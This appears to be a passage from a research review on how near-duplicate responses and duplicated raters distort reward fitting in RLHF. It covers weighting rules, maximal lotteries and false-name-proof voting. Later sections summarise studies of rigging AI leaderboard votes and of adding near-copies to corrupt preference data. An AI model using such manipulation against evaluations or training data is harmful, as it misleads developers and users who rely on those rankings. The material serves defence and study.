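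Xu and colleagues found the same result in an experiment with language models. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 usually gave the more informative answer, and simulated raters chose its answers about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on 800 pairs, with one answer from each system, picked the preferred answer in around 70% of test cases. Another, trained on 800 lists with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, did so in fewer than half, because the three GPT-4 answers split the raters' choices. Each got only about 23%, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got about 30%. The published results cover one prompt, and GPT-4 also simulated the raters, but Xu and colleagues report similar results for other prompts.

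Breaking each choice into pairs, with the favorite beating every other response on the list, would not help. In the example with three responses, each popular response would beat the unpopular one in 30% of lists and lose to it in 40%. Full rankings would solve this problem because 60% of raters place both popular responses above the unpopular one.

Xu and colleagues found no such failure when standard RLHF uses ordinary pairs. This is consistent with the 40/30/30 example, because a reversal requires at least three kinds of response and their model has only two. The popular kind wins 60% of its comparisons with the other kind and half of those with its own, so it keeps the higher Borda score however many copies there are.

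Inclusive learning, which trains the policy's probabilities to match the raters' choices, also goes wrong, even with pairwise comparisons. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first of two ideas, and there are 10 ways to phrase it but 100 ways to phrase the second. Inclusive learning makes each phrasing of the first idea 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the second, so the first idea has a total weight of 15 against 100 and appears only 13% of the time. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) has the same flaw. Xu and colleagues expect both methods to favor long answers, which have more possible wordings. Standard RLHF avoids this particular problem because it rescales the starting model's probabilities, and an idea's total starting probability does not rise just because more phrasings share it.

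### How common near-duplicates are

Procaccia and colleagues say their results do not show how often near-duplicates occur in practice. The effect of near-duplicates also depends on the raters, so they call for research on which groups of raters make it a problem. Other researchers have since measured how repetitive model outputs are, but not how much the repetition distorts a deployed reward model.

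In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 language models to each of 100 open-ended questions from real users. They compared the responses' embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a question was above 0.8. The average between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so drawing candidates from several models does not guarantee variety. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

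However, two responses can be highly similar without making the same point. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas and found a median similarity of about 0.7. Depending on how they identified the ideas, 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in the original study exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real, but less than one would infer from the raw figures.

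This also complicates using embeddings to define near-duplicates. Metaphors comparing time to a river and to a thief can have similar embeddings, but a rater may love one and dislike the other. Rewards can then change sharply between nearby embeddings, so the guarantee may apply only to responses with a similarity well above 0.8.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore also had a language model label the content of each response. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time from 15 recent models, and in 90.2% of 2,150 responses from the original study's models. If raters compared responses drawn from such a pool, a metaphor's Borda score would mostly reflect how often raters preferred it to river metaphors. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested. They had no reliable human responses for comparison, so people might favor rivers too, but the fitted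 rewards would still depend just as much on the number of river metaphors in the pool.

There is less evidence about preference datasets themselves. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored the pairs in five public datasets with a separate reward model. In one of them, HelpSteer, the score differences clustered around zero, which the paper attributes to near-identical responses. This evidence is indirect, because two quite different responses can also earn similar scores. The paper also found that two other datasets, TuluDPO and UltraFeedback, overlap substantially, so a developer who combines them without checking for duplicates will count some comparisons twice.

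Exact matching can miss many near-duplicates. In 13,197 user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found 5.81% duplicates by exact matching and 31.32% by a method that also catches texts with nearly the same word sequences. The proportions for responses may differ, and neither method would catch a thorough paraphrase.

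In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) examined the sets of responses that raters typically choose from, using 21 language models and everyday prompts such as requests for travel advice. On average, a set of four independently sampled responses included at least one that expressed traditional values 15% of the time, and at least one that stressed economic and physical security 30% of the time. In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, a substantial share in each country preferred these kinds of responses. Asking a single model to write four responses with diverse values raised the figures to 60% and 53%. A clone-robust rule could stop repeated answers from distorting the rewards, but it couldn't show how much raters would have liked answers they never saw.

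## Rules that discount near-duplicate responses

Near-duplicate responses distort standard reward fitting because each one counts in full as another response to compare against. Procaccia and colleagues propose a rule that keeps the near-duplicates in the dataset but gives each one less weight, so that ten versions of an answer count for about as much as one.

### Weights from the surrounding space

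The weighted maximum likelihood rule treats each response as a point in a reference space S, which should contain all the responses a model could give.

1. Assign every point of S to the nearest response in the dataset, splitting ties evenly.
2. Give each response x a weight w(x) equal to the share of S assigned to it. The weights add up to 1.
3. Multiply each comparison's term in the usual objective by the product of the two responses' weights, and each response's penalty term by its own weight.

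The fitted rewards then minimise

− Σ w(x) w(y) p(x ≻ y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives the same balance as in the standard fit, except that each opponent now counts according to its weight:

Σ w(y) p(x ≻ y) = Σ w(y) σ(r(x) − r(y)) + λ r(x).

Both sums run over all responses y, and x ties with itself. The rule is therefore still a Borda count, but with opponents drawn differently. The standard score is x's win rate against a response drawn from the dataset, while the weighted score is its win rate against the response nearest to a point drawn uniformly from S. If the responses are evenly spread over S, the two rankings agree.

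Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with three responses at corners of a unit square, then add a near-duplicate of the response at (1, 1), placed at (0.9, 1). The last column repeats the calculation with a closer near-duplicate, at (0.99, 1).

| Response | No copy | Copy at (0.9, 1) | Copy at (0.99, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.34 | 0.3713 |
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.239875 | 0.2488 |
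| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| The copy | – | 0.395125 | 0.3775 |
| (1, 1) and the copy together | 0.375 | 0.420125 | 0.3800 |

The copy takes nearly all of its weight from the original, and the more similar the two are, the less weight the other responses lose. Because raters have similar preferences about similar responses, the copy also has almost the same win rates as the original. In the objective, the two together therefore count as roughly one response with nearly the original's weight.

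In the proof, a copy at distance ε changes the weights and the win rates by amounts proportional to ε, which moves the fitted rewards by at most a multiple of √ε. Reducing this bound by a factor of 10 therefore requires a copy 100 times closer. The multiple grows when λ is small or when some response has very little weight, so the permitted distance depends on the set of responses. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem under their stricter definition, in which one distance must work for every set, but the published proof does not show that such a distance exists.

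In the earlier example with rater types of 40%, 30% and 30%, copying c moved first place from a to b. Suppose a, b and c each have a third of the space and the copy halves c's weight, leaving each version with a sixth.

| Response | Standard score, one c | Standard score, two c's | Weighted score, one c or two |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.530 | 0.510 | 0.530 |
| b | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.500 |
| c | 0.470 | 0.478 | 0.470 |

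Response a wins again. The split between the two versions of c need not be even, because both have the same win rates.

Splitting weight unevenly between a response and its near-duplicate can do harm when data are scarce. In the unit square, the newly added response gets more than 94% of the pair's weight. If raters had compared the original a thousand times and the new response ten times, the fit would depend mostly on those ten comparisons.

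### The "Describe Paris" experiment

Procaccia and colleagues tested the rule on a single prompt, "Describe Paris", using OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to write the answers and simulate the raters. Among the raters, 40% really liked romance, were mildly interested in art and were very uninterested in food. Another 30% preferred food, then romance, then art, and the last 30% preferred art, then food, then romance. These preferences match the example above, with romance as a, art as b and food as c.

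The researchers built two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. For each comparison, they drew two topics at random, possibly the same one twice, and had the model write a new description of Paris focused on each. They then drew a type of rater and had the model choose between the descriptions as that type of rater. The first dataset used the topics food, art and romance. The second added "restaurants" as a near-copy of food, which raised the expected share of food-related descriptions from a third to a half.

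Small neural networks learned the rewards from text embeddings reduced to 1,500 dimensions. The researchers estimated the weights by drawing 100,000 random points from the reference space and finding the description nearest to each. They averaged the results over 20 training runs.

With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward on the first dataset and art on the second. With the weighted fit, the average rewards for the three topics stayed roughly the same. This stability alone is weak evidence, since a network that had learned nothing would also be stable. But when the researchers repeated the weighted fit with a reference space closer to the observed embeddings, romance had the highest average reward on both datasets.

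The experiment shows that the reversal does not depend on the theory's idealised assumptions, because each description appeared in only one comparison and no formula generated the choices. It does not measure how often such reversals happen, because the researchers picked tastes that would produce one and told the model which topics to write about. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that answers to the plain question might be more balanced. They also did not train a chatbot on either reward function or compare the weights with the simpler remedy of merging the two food topics.

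### A general theory of clone-proof weights

Nearest-region weights are only one way to make copies share influence. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, ask which properties any such weights should have. Their main application is AI benchmarks, where several similar tasks can dominate a total score, but the theory covers any finite set of points with distances between them. They propose these axioms:

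- Positivity: every element has a positive weight.
- Symmetry: if swapping elements leaves all the distances in the set unchanged, those elements have equal weights.
- Clone fairness: elements that are very close together have nearly equal weights.
- Continuity: moving every element slightly changes each weight only slightly.
- Locality: adding a near-copy of an element hardly affects the weights of elements farther than some distance α from it.

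Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that symmetry and clone fairness conflict with a stronger requirement than locality, that a group of near-copies always has about the same total weight as the single element it replaces. By symmetry, two elements have a weight of 1/2 each. If two near-copies replace one of them, they get 1/4 each. If two much closer copies then replace one of those near-copies, they get 1/8 each. The group still has a total weight of 1/2, but its three members have weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Clone fairness requires these weights to be nearly equal, because all three members can be arbitrarily close together. Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep clone fairness and require only locality.

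They then construct weights that satisfy all five axioms when distances are straight-line (Euclidean) distances. They draw a ball of radius r around each element and divide each region the balls cover equally among the elements whose balls contain it. An element's weight is its share of the total volume covered. Two near-copies have almost the same ball, so they receive almost equal shares of its volume. Adding a close copy of an element hardly affects the weight of any element at least 2r away, because that element's ball doesn't overlap the original's. Averaging the weights over several radii preserves the axioms.

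By these standards, the nearest-region weights do poorly. In the unit square, the original has a weight of 0.025 and its near-copy 0.395. As the copy moves closer, the original's weight shrinks toward zero, but when the two coincide, it jumps to half the pair's total. Berriaud and Wattenhofer warn that someone trying to corrupt a dataset could add near-copies to strip the original elements of their weight.

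For reward fitting, however, a group's total weight matters more than how it is divided within the group, and under the ball-based weights, copies can change that total. Put two elements one unit apart on a line and let r be 1. Each has a weight of 1/2. Adding an exact copy of the first raises the combined weight of the first and its copy to 5/9. As more copies are added, their total approaches 2/3, because they take a growing share of the weight where the balls overlap. If a developer used these weights to fit rewards, adding a copy could shift the rewards by an amount that does not shrink as the copy gets closer. The rule would then fail Procaccia and colleagues' definition of robustness. The harm is limited, since only responses within 2r of each other are affected and raters' rewards for such responses are similar if r is small.

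The ball-based weights are also hard to compute exactly. Berriaud and Wattenhofer estimate them by random sampling, and the number of samples they need does not depend on the dimension of the space. But for 100 elements, their simplest algorithm needs about 400 million sample points per element to guarantee an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence, and the average weight is itself only 0.01. That figure covers the worst case, and they also describe faster versions. The construction fails for some other measures of distance, such as city-block distance, under which balls around equally distant elements can overlap by different amounts. Whether any weights satisfy the axioms under those measures is an open question.

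### Dependence on the chosen space

With these weights, developers no longer need to find every duplicate, but the main objection to all of them is that someone still has to specify when two responses are similar. Halpern and colleagues observe that the guarantee for weighted maximum likelihood holds only for a fixed embedding, distance and reference space.

The choice of reference space can decide the winner. With a at (0, 0), b at (1, 0) and c at (1, 1) in the unit square, and the raters from the earlier example, the weighted scores are 0.516 for a, 0.500 for b and 0.484 for c. Extending the space to the right, so that it is two units wide and still one unit high, changes the weights of a, b and c from 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375 to 0.1875, 0.375 and 0.4375, and b overtakes a by 0.535 to 0.531. The responses, raters and comparisons stay the same, but the space now includes more possible responses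 that nobody has written. In this example, b beats a whenever c's region covers more than about 42% of the space.

The Paris experiment used the unit cube as its main reference space, and Procaccia and colleagues concede that much of it may not correspond to reasonable answers. A random point in a 1,500-dimensional unit cube is typically about 22 units from the origin, while OpenAI's embeddings have length 1, so nearly all the reference points were far from any real description. Their second reference space stays closer to the data, but it is also the researchers' choice.

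Berriaud and Wattenhofer consider a single radius less arbitrary than a whole reference space. But a radius is hard to choose in high dimensions. In 1,500 dimensions, two balls of equal radius whose centers are a fifth of that radius apart share only about 0.01% of their volume. A response that close to another would therefore count as almost entirely new, so the radius would have to be many times larger than the distance at which responses count as copies.

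Nearest-region weights favor isolated responses, so someone who understands the embedding could make c count for more by writing a version of it that lands in an empty part of the space. Raters may also see responses that are close in the embedding as very different, as with the river and thief metaphors.

Standard fitting also has this problem, since its pool of opponents is whatever mixture of answers the developers happened to sample. Weighted fitting is an improvement because it makes the choice of mixture explicit, so other people can inspect and criticise it. But the choice still needs a justification, and neither the embedding nor the raters' comparisons provide one.

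### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Another approach needs no distances at all. Write m(x, y) for the margin by which raters prefer x to y, that is, p(x ≻ y) − p(y ≻ x). A lottery is a set of probabilities for choosing among the responses. A lottery p is maximal if no other lottery q beats it on average, so that for every q

Σ p(x) q(y) m(x, y) ≥ 0.

If one response beats all the others head to head, the maximal lottery always chooses it. Otherwise, the lottery randomizes among several responses, just as the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors randomizes among the three moves.

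*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) recommends the maximal lottery for training language models. In its five-person example, adding a clone of red makes the Borda count elect red, although three of the five prefer blue. The maximal lottery chooses blue with or without the clone.

A developer can approximate a maximal lottery with Nash learning from human feedback. This method fits a model that predicts which of two responses raters would prefer, rather than one that assigns a reward to each response. It then uses self-play to search for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the result is a maximal lottery if nothing else constrains the policy.

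Gölz and colleagues give an argument for maximal lotteries that doesn't involve clones. Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and 1, multiplied by a factor η that measures how consistently they choose the better response. As Halpern and colleagues summarise the result, when η is large and each rater makes one comparison, any rule can fall short of the best possible average reward by a factor of about η/2 in the worst case. Maximal lotteries do no worse than that, while standard fitting can fall short by a factor of at least about η.

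Halpern and colleagues report that exact copies do not affect a maximal lottery but that a near-copy can, however close it is to the original. They do not say whether the near-copy changes the two versions' total probability or only how that probability is split between them. The 40/30/30 example helps to answer this. Its majorities form a cycle in which a beats b by 0.28, b beats c by 0.28, and c beats a by 0.10. In such a cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the lottery gives a and c 42.5% each and b 15%.

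Suppose we add a version of c that does exactly as well as c against a and b and wins 50.1% of its comparisons with c. The two versions' total probability stays at 42.5%, but all of it goes to the new version, and the original's probability drops to zero. The same happens if the new version wins 50.0001% of those comparisons.

If the new version also does slightly better against a, with a margin larger by 0.01, the total falls slightly, from 42.5% to 41.8%. In general, a close enough near-copy can shift the total only slightly, provided that the original set has just one maximal lottery. This is because, as a near-copy approaches the original, the limit of the resulting lotteries must be a maximal lottery for the set with an exact copy, and in that set the group's total is the same as before.

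Ties are the exception. If a and b each win half of their comparisons against each other, every mixture of the two is maximal, including an even split. A new version of b that wins 50.1% of its comparisons against both then gets all the probability, so the total for b and its near-duplicate may double. Near-ties have almost the same problem. If a wins 50.1% of its comparisons with b, adding a slightly better version of b can move all the probability from a to b's group. A closer copy would be harmless here, but no single distance is close enough for every set of responses.

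Developers also usually penalise the policy for drifting from the starting model, and this changes both results. With a penalty of strength τ, the final probability of y is proportional to its starting probability times exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ), where P(y ≻ π) is the rate at which y beats the policy's responses. Two near-duplicates have almost the same rate, so they split the group's probability in roughly the same ratio as in the starting model, and the sudden jump disappears.

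However, the total now depends on the starting probabilities. Suppose a developer trains on a fixed list of responses and gives each the same starting probability. Under a heavy penalty, adding a copy of c to the list would raise the probability of c's group from about a third to about a half. A language model that writes its own responses does not have this problem, because its starting probabilities do not depend on such a list.

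Maximal lotteries also have drawbacks. In the example, the lottery chooses c as often as a, although c has the lowest average reward. Its expected reward is 2.30, compared with 2.53 for always choosing a, as the weighted fit would under strong training. The lottery also requires reliable win rates between all pairs of responses. In practice, a neural network has to estimate most of them, so the result again depends on which responses the network treats as similar.

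### Loss functions that imitate other voting rules

Changing the loss function is a smaller step than giving up rewards. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design smooth losses that imitate the Copeland rule and the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the raters' comparisons. They assess whether these and other losses satisfy majority, unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, and whether the losses elect any response that beats all others head to head, but do not assess independence of clones.

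Copeland fails independence of clones, as Tideman found, and so does Kemeny. In the 40/30/30 example, a, b and c tie under Copeland, with one win and one loss each. Adding a copy of c gives b a second win and a a second loss, so b comes first. Kemeny initially chooses the ranking a, b, c, which contradicts only c's margin of 0.10 over a, rather than b, c, a, which contradicts only a's margin of 0.28 over b. With three versions of c, the first ranking contradicts margins totaling 0.30 and the second still contradicts only 0.28, so b replaces a in first place. A training loss that reproduced either rule faithfully would have the same fault.

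Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) study unanimity and majority consistency in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, and also leave clone-robustness aside. But near-duplicates are central to their examples of how unanimity fails. In these examples, rewards are a linear function of a response's embedding, and a second version of a response is placed very close to the first. All voters prefer the new version, yet the fitted reward ranks it lower. The order of two near-duplicates has almost no effect on the loss, so the comparisons between more distant responses determine the direction in which rewards increase. The two rewards remain almost equal, so a fit can meet the first condition of clone-robustness and still contradict every voter's preference between the two.

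Hollender and Kraiczy show that the problem persists with more flexible functions, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks. Better data can remove it when rewards are linear. If the differences between compared responses have the same length and point equally often in every direction, and at least two voters have different tastes, the fitted reward function agrees with every unanimous preference, though it can still contradict majorities. Near-duplicates make this even coverage harder to achieve because they repeat the same few directions.

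These results also show that the guarantee for weighted maximum likelihood does not extend to the neural networks that developers train, because the proof assumes that each response's reward can be adjusted independently.

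## Duplicated and near-identical raters

Suppose a dataset contains 100 identical sets of judgments. One person may have opened 100 accounts, 100 people may happen to agree, or a developer may have asked one AI model to judge everything 100 times. The data look the same in all three cases but should be counted differently. The person with 100 accounts should have one vote, and the 100 people should have 100. The AI model has no claim to a vote, so its labels matter only as evidence of what people want or which answer is correct.

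Matching judgments alone don't show why raters agree. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) makes this point about AI models, which may agree because they reason independently, because they saw the same test material, or because they share parts of their training. The same problem arises with user accounts, especially on open platforms such as Chatbot Arena, where any visitor can write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026).

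Independence of clones does not protect against duplicated raters, because it concerns extra candidates, not extra ballots. Suppose 60 raters prefer a and 40 prefer b. If one of the 40 opens 21 more accounts and votes the same way from each, b wins by 61 to 60 under instant runoff, ranked pairs and any other rule that picks the majority winner between two options. The two candidates are not clones, since Tideman's definition excludes a group that contains every candidate. Giving near-duplicate responses less weight does not help either, because the new accounts change the win rates. A rule that treats all raters alike and depends on how many hold each preference has to count each new account as another person.

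### Voting under several names

A rule is false-name-proof if no voter can gain by casting extra votes under other identities. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, distinguish two versions. The weaker version covers only exact copies of the voter's own ballot, as when someone keeps refreshing a web page and choosing the same option. The stronger version also covers extra ballots that differ from the original. Researchers usually also require participation, meaning that no voter does better by not voting.

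Even the weaker version, combined with participation, means that the outcome can depend on which rankings voters hold but not on how many voters hold each one. In Bonifacio and Fioravanti's proof, a voter's double joins the election. False-name-proofness requires the original voter to like the result without the double at least as much as the result with the double. Participation requires the double to like the result with their ballot at least as much as the result without it. Because the two voters have the same ranking, with no ties, both results must be the same. A vote of 99 to 1 must therefore have the same result as a vote of 1 to 99, so a deterministic rule has to favor one option in advance.

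*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies the rules that remain possible if a rule may use chance and must treat all options alike. Such a rule picks an option at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and chooses the one every voter prefers, or flips a fair coin between them if there is no such option.

With two options, a and b, the most responsive of these rules picks the unanimous choice if there is one and otherwise flips a fair coin. When each option has one vote, a has a 50% chance of winning because the rule treats the options alike. A second vote for a can't raise that chance, because a's supporter could then gain by voting again under a false name, and it can't lower the chance, because a genuine second supporter would then do better not to vote. The same argument applies to every later vote. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting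 Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) points out that the rule still flips a coin at 100 votes to 1.

Rules with a built-in default avoid the coin flip. For example, when voters can choose any number of items from a list, the rule can accept an item if anyone votes for it, or only if everyone does. A developer uses this kind of rule when they discard every response that at least one rater flags as dangerous. Further flags make no difference, so nobody gains from a second account, but one malicious account can block any response.

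Wagman and Conitzer's main results concern extra votes that cost something. Let c be the cost of an additional identity as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. An extra vote can then raise an option's chance by up to c without making a false identity worthwhile. The best false-name-proof rule still accepts a unanimous choice, and otherwise lets the leading option win with probability

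1/2 + c × (its lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1.

With c = 0.15, an option that leads by 5 votes to 2 wins 95% of the time. The outcome is random only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2c). Such close results become rare as the number of voters grows, so the probability of choosing the majority's option approaches 1.

This result holds only if each manipulator acts alone. If the options are tied at two votes each and both supporters of a add one vote, a's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, so each supporter gains 0.30 and pays only 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer also find the best rule that withstands group manipulation, but it is much less responsive to votes. Under this rule, the option that leads by 5 to 2 wins only 66% of the time. If c is 0.1 and each option has between a third and two thirds of the support, the rule chooses the minority's option at least 40% of the time in very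 large elections.

For a company that profits from a chatbot's ranking or behaviour, c may be tiny. If an account costs a thousandth of what the result is worth, the first rule picks the leading option with certainty only when it is ahead by at least 500 votes. That is a small lead on a site with millions of votes, but most pairs of responses in a preference dataset get only a few votes.

### How far copies move a result

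Because false-name-proofness is so demanding, developers may settle for rules that a few false accounts can change only a little. Suppose 100 raters score a response from 0 to 10, with 20 raters giving each score from 2 to 6. One person then adds accounts that all report 10. The last column shows how often an account drawn at random would be one of the added ones.

| Added accounts | Mean | Median | Chance of drawing an added account |
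|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4 | 0% |
| 10 | 4.55 | 4 | 9.1% |
| 25 | 5.20 | 5 | 20.0% |
| 50 | 6.00 | 5 | 33.3% |
| 99 | 6.98 | 6 | 49.7% |
| 101 | 7.01 | 10 | 50.2% |

Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must control to push the result as far as they like. The mean has a breakdown point of zero. With no upper limit on scores, a single false report of 1,000 would move it from 4 to 13.9. The median's breakdown point is one half, because it stays within the range of the honest scores as long as most accounts are honest.

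A random draw has a breakdown point of zero in the strict sense, since even one false account has some chance of deciding the result. But adding more false accounts never makes their influence jump. If the trained model makes a new draw for each answer, the share of answers they control equals their share of all accounts.

The median's guarantee of staying within the range of honest scores is weak when honest raters are deeply divided, because that range can span the whole scale. Suppose 51 raters give a response 0 and 49 give it 10, the two ends of the scale. Three more accounts reporting 10 move the median from 0 to 10, while the mean rises only from 4.90 to 5.05.

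The median is not false-name-proof either, although it is strategyproof under suitable conditions. Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite a 2011 result by Todo and co-authors about choices along a single scale. It shows that any false-name-proof rule that is efficient and treats voters alike keeps a fixed default unless all voters are on the same side of it, in which case the rule picks the position of the voter closest to the default. These rules, too, ignore how many people hold each view.

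Research on corruption-robust RLHF tries to limit the harm from false comparisons, but it has to assume that there aren't too many of them. Mandal (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, lets an adversary alter a fixed fraction of the comparisons. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) assumes that most comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model and that a few contain an added bias toward one response, which the method estimates together with the rewards. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, allow at most C reversed labels over all of training. Their bound on the lost reward has one part that remains even with clean data and another that is proportional to C.

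In work on corrupted rewards, *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) allows false data to be arbitrarily misleading but requires that it make up less than half of the total. Beyond one half, an adversary could make the data look exactly as it would if the honest and false parts were swapped. Someone who can open accounts freely can supply more than half of the data.

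These methods also assume a single correct reward function and treat departures from it as errors. If 10% of raters sincerely want something different, their comparisons may look like 10% corruption. A similar problem affects Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, who consider the votes that ChatGPT collects when it shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. They propose showing answers from a stronger and a weaker model and estimating each user's attentiveness η from

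P(user prefers the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2),

where μ is the rate at which fully attentive users prefer it. If μ is 0.7, someone who chooses the stronger model half the time gets an estimate near zero, and the method discards their labels. This removes people who click at random. But it may also remove careful users who like the weaker model's style, and it would keep 100 false accounts that usually favor the stronger model.

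### Vote manipulation on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards provide the best evidence of what false votes can do, because they rank AI models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to votes from an open pool of raters. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied more than 100,000 votes on 55 models from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. They found that manipulating under 2% of the votes could move many models up two or three places. With about 10,000 manipulated votes, some models rose 15 to 20 places.

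Earlier work found effects of similar size. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that moving a model by one place took fewer than 1,000 votes. Low-ranked models were easier to move because they had received fewer votes. Raising the lowest-ranked model in the study by four places took 381 votes, compared with 3,127 for the fifth-ranked model. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that the most effective strategies raised the chosen models by about 10 places with 20,000 added votes.

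First place can depend on even fewer votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, changed which model ranked first in a dataset of 57,477 votes by reversing three of them. The top two models must have been almost tied, so this result is little evidence about the rest of the ranking. In another dataset, MT-Bench, changing the top model required reversing 1.37% of the votes. Making one model overtake another by more than the statistical uncertainty took 13 times as many changes on average. Random changes hardly affected the rankings.

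Fleisig and colleagues calculated all these figures from stored data and deliberately did not try to change rankings on the live site. For their main results, they also assume that a manipulator can tell which models wrote the answers. The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so LMArena's text leaderboard, with more than 5 million votes, would be much harder to manipulate than its smaller code and search leaderboards.

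Fleisig and colleagues also tested copies of the models being ranked, which corresponds to cloning responses. Adding ten copies of one model raised another from 19th place to 4th. Giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8, although the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

### Weighting raters by similarity

*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) proposes a defence that needs no information about identities. Its main example is a news feed flooded with similar posts from coordinated accounts, and it mentions RLHF only as another possible use. The defence extends Berriaud and Wattenhofer's earlier weights, which required straight-line distances, to any measure of distance. The distance between two raters, for example, might be the share of comparisons on which they disagree.

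1. Choose a distance α as the largest radius to consider.
2. For a given radius r between 0 and α, link every two raters who are at most r apart.
3. Put linked raters in the same class if they have exactly the same links to everyone else. Give each class the same total weight and divide it equally among the members.
4. Average each rater's weight over all radii from 0 to α.

Suppose there are 10 raters, all more than α apart, and one of them adds 90 accounts, so that any two of this person's 91 accounts are 0.05α apart. With equal votes, the person controls 91% of the total. With similarity weights, the accounts count separately only for the smallest 5% of radii. For the other 95%, they form a single class with a tenth of the weight. Averaged over all radii, the person gets about 14% of the weight, and adding more accounts at the same spacing cannot raise this above 14.5%. Exact copies would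 get 10% in total, the same as the original account had alone.

Berriaud and colleagues prove that the total weight of a group of near-copies has an upper limit that does not depend on the number of copies, but this limit is loose. If the weights average evenly over the radii, the limit includes a term equal to 2n²ρ/α, where n is the number of original items and ρ is the largest distance between a copy and its original. With 30 original items, this term alone exceeds 100% unless every copy is within α/1800 of its original.

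The simulations gave better results than the proof guarantees. One simulation added 20 variants of one post to a feed of 26. The variants and their original made up nearly half of the feed under equal weighting, but similarity weights reduced their share to about that of a few independent posts. In random feeds of 30 posts, the variants' share levelled off as their number grew.

The same simulation shows the main drawback. Six of the 26 posts were similar because independent users had similar views, and these posts lost weight too. Berriaud and colleagues acknowledge that this is unavoidable if the distance measure can't tell sincere agreement from coordination.

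That objection is serious for raters. Suppose 60 raters share one outlook, 30 share another and 10 share a third, with large distances between the groups. Each group gets a third of the weight, so a rater in the smallest group counts six times as much as one in the largest. If the two smaller groups both prefer b to a, b wins with two thirds of the weight, although 60% of raters prefer a. Berriaud and Wattenhofer themselves, in their earlier paper, contrast voting, where equal treatment of voters is essential, with AI benchmarks, where tasks need not get equal weight.

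Whether the objection applies depends on what the comparisons are for. If raters judge which of two answers is factually correct, 60 people who all rely on the same newspaper provide less evidence than 60 who checked independently, so discounting their agreement makes sense. But if raters express what they want from a chatbot, each person's wishes count no matter how many others share them.

Similarity weights also reward people for appearing unusual. Berriaud and colleagues expect attackers to respond by spreading their copies farther apart. An honest rater could likewise gain weight by answering differently from their allies on questions they don't care about.

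### Controlling who can vote

It is usually better to deal with multiple accounts before anyone votes, by controlling who can become a rater. Identity checks address the problem directly by making the number of accounts match the number of people. Wagman and Conitzer mention a proposal under which even limited verification would remove the incentive to use false names. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that leaderboards require voters to log in and verify themselves, and look for voters whose choices always help the same model. They concede that manipulation would remain hard to detect if many people shared in it or if the manipulators voted honestly most of the time. Verification also reduces raters' privacy and may exclude people without the right documents.

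A developer can avoid open voting by hiring a fixed pool of raters. Cai and Li note that companies can monitor hired annotators, whereas users have no particular reason to answer carefully. However, users know more about their own questions, and a small hired pool may share a language, employer or outlook that most users don't.

Verified people can still have unequal influence, because some label far more pairs than others. If one person labels 1,000 pairs and 50 others label 10 each, that person supplies two thirds of the data. A cap on each person's total weight corrects this, but only if the developer knows which accounts belong to the same person.

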